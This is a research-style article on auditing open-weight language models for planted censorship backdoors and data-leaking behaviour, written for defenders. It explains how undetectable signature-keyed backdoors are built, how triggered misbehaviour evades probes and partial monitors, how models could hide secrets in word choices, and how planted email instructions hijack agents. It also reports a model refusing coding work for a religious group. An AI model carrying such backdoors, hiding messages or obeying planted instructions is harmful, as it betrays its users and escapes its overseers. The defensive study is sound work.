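
They conclude that an attacker can't hide the backdoor without weakening it. That is true of this example, but it's only partly reassuring. A censor might accept a refusal that works half the time if the topic then falls to 31st place, where a busy auditor might not look.

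### Reading features against a reference panel

A feature is a pattern of internal activity that tends to appear with a particular concept, such as a city or a sarcastic tone. Researchers often find features with a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to rebuild a model's activity from a few patterns at a time. They normally have to train a new autoencoder and interpret its features for each model.

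In *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models*, Wu and Che (2026) reduce this work by building one library of features from four models they have already studied. To audit a new model, they measure how much of its activity the library can reproduce, then train a second, smaller library on the remainder. If somebody planted an unusual objective in the new model, it should appear in that remainder.

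To test this, they planted hidden objectives in a Mistral model and a Qwen model, such as promoting a fictional dessert brand or Ptolemy's astronomy. In all six runs, a feature for the planted objective ranked first among the remaining features. Suppressing the identified features reduced the planted behaviour to zero without affecting unrelated answers. Two established methods, which they retrained for the Mistral model, didn't rank the objective first.

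The Qwen model also had leftover features that nobody had planted, which were active in text that justified emergency powers, suspending media during unrest, and putting order before individual rights. Strengthening or weakening these features changed how often the model refused political questions and how often it framed its answers in terms of law and order. This would be a useful lead for someone checking for censorship, because it connects a slant in the answers to specific features inside the model.

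But Wu and Che describe the finding as relative to their prompts and their panel of four reference models. If all four shared a slant, it would look normal when compared with the library. The library also left about 59% of the variation in Mistral's activity and 73% in Qwen's unexplained, so unusual features aren't necessarily suspicious. And a planted dessert brand is conspicuous. The tests provide little evidence about features that stay inactive until a secret phrase appears, since an auditor's prompts might never activate them.

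### Watching for the moment a trigger fires

A probe is a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that probes have detected, with an AUROC above 99%, when a backdoored model was about to misbehave. This means a probe would score a randomly chosen triggered case higher than a randomly chosen ordinary one more than 99% of the time. Some of these probes learned from generic pairs of statements that did not contain the trigger.

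Such a probe is useful to someone who runs the model for a long time and wants to know when something odd happens, but it doesn't find the trigger for an auditor. If triggers are rare, even a good probe can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose a probe catches 99% of triggered prompts and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. If one prompt in 100,000 contains the trigger, there will be about 1,000 false alarms for each real one.

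The results also come from models that researchers had backdoored themselves. The same review warns that a probe may fail on another family of models, or on a backdoor trained to evade that probe. Frank's classifiers perfectly separated questions that had been labeled at random, which is another reason to require tests on unseen prompts.

Finding a feature that signals a trigger may not be enough to disable the backdoor. *LLM Forensics* (2026) planted a harmless backdoor that made models with 1 and 8 billion weights switch from English to French or German. Some features separated triggered prompts from others almost perfectly but didn't control the switch. Suppressing other features stopped it. An auditor who finds a feature that signals a trigger should therefore check that removing it changes the model's answers.

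### Audits with a planted objective

Wu and Che's experiment is a small example of a wider practice in which one group hides an objective in a model and another tries to find it. Because the organizers know the hidden objective, they can measure how well the auditors' tools work. Marks and colleagues ran such an exercise in 2025. Auditors in these exercises question the model, study its training data and examine its features. Haselhorst and colleagues call this kind of audit feasible but labour-intensive.

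AI agents can now do some of that work. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool made by training one copy of a model to describe the model's internal activity in words and another to rebuild the activity from the description. On a benchmark that requires a full investigation of a deliberately misaligned model, agents with this tool did better than agents without it. They could sometimes succeed without the model's training data, which matters because many makers of open models don't publish theirs. But the training rewards descriptions for how accurately the activity can be rebuilt from them, not directly for being true.

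Other tools compare a model before and after fine-tuning. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) reports that comparing individual neurons helps an auditor find hidden behaviours. Diff Mining, a method listed by the research training programme MATS in May 2026, identified more than a third of the biases that researchers had planted, without targeted questions. That is a good result for an untargeted search, but the method may still have missed more than half of the biases. An auditor could use such tools on Covenant-72B's chat training, since Covenant AI published the model from both before and after that stage.

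An auditor checking for censorship can look for refusal, but needs to find out what triggers it. Qin, Hua and colleagues studied this problem for triggers based on meaning, such as a statement that the year is 2028. They searched for a change in the model's internal activity that would make it misbehave, then looked for concepts that the change resembled. This worked on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings. *From Poisoned to Aware* instead uses reinforcement learning to train a poisoned model to state its own trigger.

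Anthropic has better access to its own models than almost any outside auditor will have, but its interpretability team judged in December 2026 that tools for reading models' internal activity were not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that the team has shifted from trying to explain neural networks completely to work that could improve safety within about 18 months. One reason is that newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so people learn less from reading the models' output.

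### Backdoors that no test can find

Better tools would help, but there is a limit in principle to what they can find. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, proved that an attacker can give any classifier a backdoor that nobody can find by querying it in a feasible amount of time. The proof assumes that nobody without the secret key can forge a digital signature with a realistic amount of computing. Software updates and online banking depend on the same assumption.

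The altered model checks whether part of the input is a valid signature for the rest. If it is, the model gives the answer the attacker wants. Otherwise it answers normally. An auditor would have to forge a signature to find any input on which the original and altered models differ. Even someone who has seen several triggered inputs can't make a new one.

This theorem applies to black-box access. With open weights, an auditor can also look for the part of the network that checks signatures. Goldwasser and colleagues also proved that a backdoor can be hidden from auditors who have the weights and the training data, but only for two simple kinds of network, with at most one hidden layer. The attacker trains on the agreed data with the agreed procedure and tampers only with the random numbers used at the start. The proof assumes that certain problems are too hard to solve in practice, such as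 finding short distances in a high-dimensional grid or a hidden cluster in a random graph.

An auditor who replays training from the attacker's random numbers will reproduce the attacker's model exactly and record a match. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that the verifier could supply the random numbers, or that several parties could generate them together. A decentralized project could do this with little extra work by deriving its starting weights from a public random draw that the coordinator doesn't control.

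Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, strengthened the result in July 2026. In their construction, the clean and backdoored models are so similar statistically that even unlimited computing power would barely help an examiner tell them apart. It covers deep feedforward networks, in which data passes straight through the layers, under three conditions:

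- The first layer compresses the input with fixed random numbers that training never changes.
- The remaining layers keep distances under control, so that small changes in their input can't cause very large changes in the output, or the reverse.
- The inputs are whole numbers within a limited range.

Ordinary language models are not among these networks, because they train their first layer along with the others and nothing forces their later layers to preserve distances. The backdoor also lets its owner change an input greatly while barely changing the output, which is different from making a model refuse on a trigger. If standard cryptographic assumptions hold, nobody else can find such pairs of inputs efficiently.

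"Undetectable" here means that an examiner's advantage over guessing is at most about √(m/n), ignoring logarithmic factors, where n is the number of inputs to the first layer and m is the number of outputs. For a layer that compresses 10,000 numbers to 100, that limit is roughly 0.1, so an examiner may still do slightly better than guessing.

Bogdanov and colleagues also describe a 2024 extension of the earlier work that does apply to some language models, even when the examiner has the weights. It uses a powerful method of scrambling programs that is far too inefficient for practical use. Even the clean models in that work have to contain scrambled programs, so the result doesn't apply to language models trained in the usual way.

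### Why most backdoors may still be findable

Some backdoors are provably undetectable, so no test can catch every backdoor, and a clean result can't guarantee that a model has none. The scanner still caught 41 of the 47 backdoored models in its two tests, and attackers can plant backdoors of that kind with ordinary fine-tuning. To be sure of evading detection, an attacker would have to plant one of the undetectable backdoors.

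Poisoned data may not be enough to do that. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, considers an attacker who can influence training only by labelling examples as triggered or not. If the resulting backdoor misses at most 5% of triggered inputs and fires on at most 5% of ordinary ones, a defender with as many labelled examples as the attacker used could run the same training and get a model that recognizes triggers equally well.

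Kaneko tested this on four language models of 7 to 9 billion weights. The attacker's success and the defender's ability to reconstruct the secret rule rose together when the rule was simple. When the rule was based on a hard cryptographic problem, neither the attacker nor the defender did better than chance.

An auditor would struggle to get labelled examples of a trigger that nobody has found. They might come from an incident, or from a poisoned batch that a coordinator caught and kept. Kaneko's theorem also doesn't cover attackers who alter the weights directly, and Covenant-72B participants submit changes to the weights. The theorem is therefore more reassuring about poisoned web pages than about the participants in a permissionless run.

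### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A defender may be able to disable a backdoor without knowing where it is. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (2024) is about this possibility, and a simple example shows how it can work. Suppose the correct answer f(x) is known to be a linear function of the input. The defender picks a random r and uses the identity

$$f(x) = f(x + r) - f(r)$$

The defender queries the model on two inputs that each look random, never on x itself. A backdoor that fires on rare inputs will probably affect neither, so the difference between the two outputs gives the right answer for x even if x contains the trigger. This works because the correct answers follow a formula that the defender knows and the attacker can't change, and nobody has a comparable formula for a fair account of a protest.

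Goldwasser and colleagues analysed another approach, which adds random noise to each input before the model processes it. This works if the defender knows roughly how much the trigger changes the input, but an attacker who knows about the noise can design a trigger to withstand it. With a language model, a user might reword each question. That could remove a trigger that depends on an exact phrase, but a reworded question about a banned party would still contain the party's name.

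The most obvious remedy is further training on clean data, but the evidence for it is mixed. Microsoft notes that several kinds of safety training failed to remove backdoors in Anthropic's experiments. According to Bullwinkel and colleagues, one of them, adversarial training, made the backdoors harder to detect. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that their signature-based backdoors can survive further training. However, *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* describes targeted latent adversarial training, which improved removal without knowledge of the trigger in the models tested.

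Researchers who plant a backdoor can check whether further training removed it by trying the trigger, but an auditor who never found the trigger can't. This matters because training may hide a behavior instead of removing it. Shone and Dunlap tested unlearning methods, which try to make models forget dangerous knowledge, and most seemed to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. Further training may be a sensible precaution for a decentralized model, but if the model then stops refusing requests, that is weak evidence that the censorship is gone unless somebody can show what caused the refusals.

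### Certifying one narrow property

Another way around the detection problem is to give a model component a structure that rules out a certain kind of backdoor, and then prove that the component has that structure. *ServeGuard* (Dahlem and Vieira, 2026) does this for adapters.

Dahlem and Vieira study safety monitors that see only part of a model's internal activity. In GPT-2, an early language model, 640 of the 768 dimensions of the internal state can be invisible to such a monitor. Checking an adapter for activity in those dimensions doesn't reveal whether it has a backdoor, because honest adapters use them too. Honest and backdoored adapters looked alike on every such measure Dahlem and Vieira tried.

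So they require the publisher to build the adapter in a particular form. If the matrix M describes what the monitor sees, the adapter's effect must be

$$\Delta = B\,C\,M$$

where B and C are matrices that the publisher trains. Anything invisible to the monitor gives Mx = 0, and therefore Δx = 0, so the adapter can't react to it. The publisher proves this with a zero-knowledge proof that keeps part of the adapter secret. Producing a proof took 6.4 to 48 seconds and checking one took less than 0.35 seconds, which is practical because the proof covers one simple equation instead of a whole training run. In tests on a model with half a billion weights, adapters built this way kept 98% to 99% of their usefulness.

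The certificate falls well short of showing that an adapter has no backdoor. A triggered refusal that works through directions the monitor reads would pass, and the monitor would have to detect it. The certificate also doesn't cover the base model, and someone has to decide whether the monitor tracks the right things. It would suit a project like the one Biswas and colleagues simulated, in which participants exchange adapters for a shared public model. If the adapters are public too, anyone can check the equation directly, without a zero-knowledge proof. No equivalent certificate exists yet for a full pre-training run.

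### When nobody holds the whole model

Every search described here except simple questioning needs the model's weights, or at least the internal activity they produce. Some developers of decentralized training want no one, including the participants, to have the full weights, because people who pay to train a model together may want to charge for its use. That is difficult if any participant can copy the model.

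A design from May 2026 does this for models split by layers. In simplified form, suppose that one participant holds the matrix W₁ and the next holds W₂. The network picks a random matrix T that has an inverse and changes both slices:

$$W_2 W_1 = \left(W_2 T^{-1}\right)\left(T W_1\right)$$

The model's answers stay the same because T and its inverse cancel out. But the network keeps replacing T, so if a participant collects slices one at a time, those copied before a change don't fit neighbouring slices copied after it. The network can replace T every 30 seconds, which slows the model only slightly.

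This protection against copying also prevents auditors from inspecting the weights. An outsider could query the model but couldn't run Microsoft's scanner, compare the model with a clean copy or build a feature library for it. The auditor would have only black-box access, and the signature theorem applies to any model under that condition. Users would also lose the protection of open weights, because they couldn't keep a private copy or run the model offline, and the network's operators could cut them off.

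Auditors could still replay the work of individual participants, as long as each one kept a record of its slice and the random changes. A project could also let an auditor assemble and search one complete snapshot, perhaps inside an enclave. The public would then have to trust the auditor's report and the hardware, and would need evidence that the model they are using is still the one in the snapshot.

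## Checking whether the model or its software can spy on users

A model can censor without any contact with its maker, but spying requires the user's information to reach somebody else. Weights are numbers and can't open a network connection, so the information has to leave through code packed into the download, the program that runs the model, the company that hosts it, a tool the model can use, or text that the user later publishes. An auditor can check each of these paths separately, and can close some of them completely without understanding the weights.

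A downloaded model can run on a machine with no connection, whereas telecoms equipment has to be on a network to work. This difference weakens the common comparison between Chinese open-weight models and Huawei's telecoms equipment, which the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) makes in a November report written with the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party. The committees make a stronger point about tracing. A company can adapt a model, rename it and build it into a product without disclosing where it came from, so users may not know which files to check.

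### Code that runs when the model loads

Pickle, an older format for saving models, stores instructions for rebuilding the model in memory. The computer follows these instructions when it loads the file, and they can include commands unrelated to the model. The main replacement, safetensors, contains only a short text header and raw numbers, so loading it can't run code, according to PyTorch's *Safetensors*. GGUF, which many people use for compressed models, also restricts files to data.

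Attackers have used pickle files against real users. *Malicious ML Model Report* (Ali, 2026) describes files on Hugging Face that, when loaded, surveyed the machine, read sensitive files and connected to outside servers. The files were already labeled unsafe, but anyone could still download them. Rapid7 also found model files there that installed remote access trojans, which let an outsider control the victim's computer.

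*DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that 9.3% of 10,023 popular Hugging Face repositories created in the year to June 2026 still contained pickle files. Hugging Face checks these files with a scanner called PickleScan, which wrongly flagged 25.1% of 706 harmless models in the paper's tests. Frequent false alarms encourage users to ignore warnings. PickleScan can also miss attacks. ReversingLabs found malicious models whose damaged files PickleScan couldn't scan properly. Qin and colleagues' own scanner caught all 92 malicious models in a benchmark they built and wrongly flagged 0.7% of the harmless ones.

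The Next Web (2026) reports that the company Protect AI scanned over four million models and found about 352,000 "unsafe or suspicious" issues in 51,700 of them. Scanners can raise many false alarms, so these figures are a poor guide to how many models are malicious.

Choosing safetensors avoids the problem if the software actually loads that file. *PickleBall* (2025) points out that publishers often keep an old pickle copy beside it. An auditor should delete that copy. Two consultants spent a week reviewing the safetensors library for Trail of Bits' *EleutherAI Security Assessment* (2023). EleutherAI's *Audit shows that safetensors is safe and ready to become the default* reports that they found no critical flaw that would let a file run code. The review was short and is now old, but a format this simple leaves less room for mistakes.

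A safe weights file isn't enough to protect users if the model also needs its own program code. *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution* (Siddiq, Romel and colleagues, 2026) counted 36,697 Hugging Face repositories with such code, 1.74% of the total. Users have to switch on a setting before the code will run, but it then has the same access to their files as any other program they start. DeepSeek-R1's repository includes such code, and Teutonic-I can't run without its own.

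Siddiq and colleagues also tried several of the scanners that Hugging Face relies on. They flagged nothing in the code that runs when a model loads, because they mainly examine saved model files. A clean label on a model's page therefore doesn't cover its custom code. Somebody has to read that code and then run the exact copy they read, since the publisher, or someone who stole the publisher's password, could change the online version later.

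### Recording what the program sends

The program that runs the model may send usage statistics, crash reports or even the prompts themselves. Reading its source code shows what the developers intended, but the program also depends on libraries that other people wrote, and an update can change any of them. The auditor can check its actual behaviour with a traffic test:

1. Install the program and the model on a spare computer, disconnect it, and confirm that the model still answers.
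2. Reconnect the computer through a separate device that records and blocks every attempted connection. Malicious software could hide its traffic from a recorder on the same computer.
3. Use the model normally for several days, with unique invented secrets in the prompts. Restart the program and let it look for updates.
4. Trace each attempted connection to the software that made it.
5. Repeat the test with connections allowed, because some programs send data only after a server replies, and search any readable traffic for the invented secrets.

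A model running on the user's own computer doesn't need a network, so the program running it should make no connections. Any attempt to connect needs an explanation, even if encryption hides what the program was trying to send.

A clean recording covers only the period of the test. If a program sends data once every 30 days at an unpredictable time, a three-day recording has a 10% chance of catching it. Permanently disconnecting the computer would stop the program from sending anything.

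The computer has to stay offline permanently or be erased completely before it reconnects, because a program could save the prompts and send them when the computer is next online. Never reconnecting it is safest, but erasing it is an option for someone who can't set aside a computer for this.

### Services, apps and weights

A hosted service receives every prompt its users send, and outsiders can't test what the company does with them, because a service that stores prompts gives the same answers as one that deletes them. Users have to trust either the company's promises or the attested hardware described earlier, which has its own weaknesses.

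News coverage often combines findings about a company's service, its app and its weights. VentureBeat, for example, lists an exposed DeepSeek database and flaws in the company's iPhone app alongside test results for its models. The exposed database and the app flaws can affect anyone who uses DeepSeek's own products, but not somebody who runs the published weights offline.

A model's behaviour can also depend on who hosts it. *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) compared answers to 100 questions on subjects that are sensitive in China. DeepSeek-R1's answers differed significantly from those of a group of mostly Western models, but the answers from the version hosted by Amazon did not. An auditor should therefore record which service or file each finding came from, and avoid applying that finding to another.

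### Agents that can send data

An attacker doesn't need to change a model's weights to make an agent with email access send out information. In agent hijacking, the attacker puts instructions in an email, web page or document that the agent will read, and the agent may follow them instead of the user's request. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, warns that hijacked agents can send out sensitive data or run malicious code.

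NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, from September 2025, reports tests of AI agents in a simulated environment. Agents based on DeepSeek's most secure model at the time were on average 12 times more likely than leading American models to follow malicious instructions. Some sent out users' login credentials. The tests show that the models were easy to trick, but aren't evidence that DeepSeek designed them to spy.

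A newer Chinese model did much better. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reports that none of 31 publicly known attacks, placed in emails, calendar events and documents, hijacked the model. When the evaluators used an automated system to search for attacks tailored to each model, GLM-5.2 withstood more attempts than the other open-weight models they tested, but fewer than the closed American ones. Resisting known attacks is therefore only partial evidence that a model will resist someone who keeps trying new ones.

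CAISI ran GLM-5.2's weights on its own servers and warns that the maker's service might give different results. CAISI's agent security tests cover only hijacking, so they wouldn't show whether an agent sends data without outside instructions.

An auditor could test whether an agent leaks private data by giving it a fake mailbox full of invented secrets and logging everything it does in a sealed test environment. Half the runs would include planted instructions to leak the secrets. If the agent leaked a secret in a run without those instructions, the auditor would suspect the weights or the agent's software. By the 3/n rule, 300 runs with no leaks would put the leak rate for similar tasks below 1% with 95% confidence, but the auditor would still know almost nothing about whether a rare trigger could cause a leak.

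Restricting the agent's tools gives a firmer guarantee. A separate program can block emails to anyone outside an approved list, and the agent can't override it as long as it has no access to the program or its settings. Every tool needs similar limits. Even a request to open a web page can leak data, because the agent can put text of its choice in the address.

### Insecure code on political prompts

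A coding assistant can expose its users by writing software with security holes that others can later exploit. If political words in a prompt make such holes more common, activists are at particular risk.

CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) tested whether irrelevant details about who the code was for, such as "run by Uyghurs", affect how secure DeepSeek-R1's code is. The researchers ran the raw weights, so filters on DeepSeek's app or service couldn't have affected the results. They gave the model 50 coding tasks and ran each task five times with each of 121 combinations of details. A language model judged how secure the code was.

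When the prompts had no added details, 19% of the answers contained vulnerable code. When the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet, 27.2% did, a relative increase of 43%. In a follow-up, DeepSeek-R1 built a Uyghur community website where anyone could open the administrator's page and see private user data. Repeated attempts always had severe flaws, while the flaws in websites for a football fan club were much less serious.

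The Tibet figure matches 68 out of 250 answers. If the baseline also came from 250 answers, a gap this large would occur by chance in about 3% of comparisons, so 120 comparisons would produce about three such gaps on average even if the details had no effect. CrowdStrike reports statistically significant effects for several terms but doesn't describe a correction for making so many comparisons. Chance is a less convincing explanation because the affected terms, including Falun Gong, Uyghurs and Tibet, are ones the Chinese government considers sensitive. The judge, which agreed with a human about whether code was vulnerable for 91% of 85 answers, is another source of uncertainty.

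CrowdStrike considers it unlikely that DeepSeek trained the model to write insecure code. It suggests that political training may have given these names negative associations that affected unrelated work, but says it lacks the information to determine the cause. The model also refused to write code for Falun Gong in 45% of cases, sometimes after planning a full answer in its reasoning.

In *Unsuccessful attempt at getting DeepSeek-R1 to generate more vulnerable code*, gersonkroiz describes a failed attempt to replicate the result using several versions of the tasks and the judge's instructions. In one experiment, the judge rated 85% of the code as vulnerable even without political terms, and a 43% rise from there would exceed 100%. The team also had no background in security and lacked details of CrowdStrike's method. The failed replication is therefore only weak evidence against the original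 finding, which still needs independent confirmation.

*SecDrift* (Bharadwaj and Chandramouleeswaran, 2026) tested prompts that named an industry, such as energy or healthcare, rather than using political terms. Across six models, naming the industry made no significant difference to how often automated tools flagged the code. The study also shows that this is hard to measure. In categories where the tools had reported no flaws, they missed flaws in 24 of 90 programs, and DeepSeek-R1 produced code for only 43% of the prompts.

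A better replication would use more tasks. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 19% to 27.2%, researchers would need about 410 independent answers for each version of the prompt. They should compare Tibet with a region that isn't politically sensitive in China, count refusals separately, and have security experts check a sample of the code.

### Information hidden in published text

Somebody could train a model to hide a user's information in its ordinary writing. Whenever two words fit equally well, the choice between them can encode one bit. With one choice every ten words, an article of about 1,300 words could carry a 128-bit encryption key. If the user published the article, anyone who knew the encoding could read the key without connecting to the user's computer.

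This path is mostly a theoretical concern. In the closest experiment described earlier, by Clarke and colleagues, lists of numbers passed on a habit that a reader couldn't see in them. But the lists carried a trait of the model that wrote them, and spying would require them to carry a user's secrets.

An auditor could give a model the same writing task many times, each time putting one of two invented secrets in the prompt, and train a classifier to tell from the text which secret the model had seen. If the classifier worked on new texts, the model would be leaking information about the secret. A failure would prove little, because encryption can make a hidden message look like random word choices.

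Users can protect themselves more reliably by keeping secrets out of any conversation whose output they plan to publish. Using a model doesn't change its weights, so a new conversation can't reveal an old one unless the software stored the old one and gave it to the model again.

### Training data that only a key holder can extract

Experiments have shown that models can also reveal sensitive training data, which can expose the people whose text was used. An auditor who has the private text can test for this by entering the opening words of a passage and seeing whether the model completes it, as Waight and colleagues did with phrases from state media. In a project such as Tapestry, each institution could run this test on its own data. A model that passes may still reveal the data in response to another prompt.

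Differential privacy, a property of some training methods, is meant to give a stronger guarantee. It limits how much one person's record can affect the result:

$$\Pr[M(D)\in E] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D')\in E]+\delta$$

Here M is the training method, D and D′ are datasets that differ in one record, and E is any set of possible results. If ε is 0.1 and δ is close to zero, including a person's record can make any result at most about 10.5% more likely, so an observer would learn very little about that person.

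A company could claim to use such a method while secretly giving someone access to the data. Bell, Thudi and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Public Verification of Private ML via Regularization*, a paper first released in December 2025, prove that outsiders can't rule this out by querying the company's service. Their argument adapts the signature backdoor of Goldwasser and colleagues:

1. The company trains a model that really does protect privacy.
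2. It creates a secret signing key and gives it to a chosen person.
3. Its service checks whether part of each query is a message with a valid signature from that key.
4. If the signature is valid, the service returns the training data. Otherwise it returns the private model's normal answer.

Outsiders can't forge the signature, so they get the same answers an honest service would give, however many questions they ask. The result shows what a dishonest company could do, but it isn't evidence that any company has done it.

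Like the earlier theorem, this one covers only black-box access. In a model that anyone can download, the weights would have to store the data. Storing a trillion tokens of pre-training text this way is unrealistic, but 10,000 private documents of 1,000 tokens each take only about 40 megabytes, compared with 144 gigabytes for Covenant-72B's weights. Running such a model offline would protect its user but not the people in the training data, because the key holder could also download a copy.

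Bell and colleagues conclude that auditors need to verify the training itself. They designed a private training method that is easier to check than to carry out. Finding the best weights can take many passes over the data, but checking them takes only one gradient calculation per training example, because the gradient is close to zero at a good solution. The verifier also checks that the trainer added the required random noise. For a simple classifier of handwritten digits, verification took 3 hours on a laptop, compared with about 100 hours for an earlier approach. But the method works only for problems where every local minimum of the error is also a global minimum, which excludes language models.

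### One model in three settings

Suppose someone wants to use Hermes 4.3. Its 36 billion weights take up about 18 gigabytes when compressed to 4 bits each, which fits in the memory of a well-equipped laptop. The table shows what the person can learn about surveillance if they run the model on a laptop that stays offline, on a rented server, or as an agent on a connected laptop with access to their email.

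| | Offline laptop | Rented server | Agent with email |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can be established outright | No prompt leaves over a network while the laptop stays disconnected | The host is able to read the prompts, unless working attested hardware prevents it | The agent can't email anyone outside an approved list, if a separate program controls all its tools |
| Rests on trust | Nobody else gets access to the laptop | The host doesn't store, share or alter anything | The email provider and the program that restricts the agent |
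| Stays open | Whether published text hides information, or code written by the model has security holes | The same questions, and whether the host keeps a copy | The same questions, and whether a new attack or a trigger could make the agent leak data to an approved contact |

A user of the rented server can record traffic from their own device and confirm that the device connects only to that server. They can't see what happens to their prompts after they arrive. The checks described earlier can show that the host runs the declared model, but the host could still save every conversation.

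The agent's list of approved recipients also protects the user less than it seems to. If an attacker controls the account of a colleague on the list, the agent can send that attacker everything in the mailbox without breaking the rule. Requiring the user to approve each message would reduce this risk if the user reads the messages carefully.

Isolating the model gives much stronger assurance than inspecting its weights. A clean scan only makes a backdoor less likely, while a laptop that stays offline cannot leak data over the network even if the model has a backdoor. The user can confirm the isolation by removing the network hardware, which requires no knowledge of neural networks.

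The main drawback of isolation is that it makes the model less useful. The model can't search the web, read new messages or check whether police have closed a road, so the user loses most of what makes an agent valuable. That is a serious loss for the activists Gladstein works with. The user also has to install updates by hand. Running the model on a laptop limits its size. Covenant-72B would need about 36 gigabytes of memory even at 4 bits per weight, and compression can make answers worse, as it did in the tests by Schnabl and colleagues.

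A dissident could divide the work between two machines, handling names, plans and drafts only on the offline laptop and using a connected device to look up public information. The searches could still reveal a lot to the search company. For example, looking up a government building's opening hours, the nearest hospital and the law on public assembly could suggest that the user is planning a protest.
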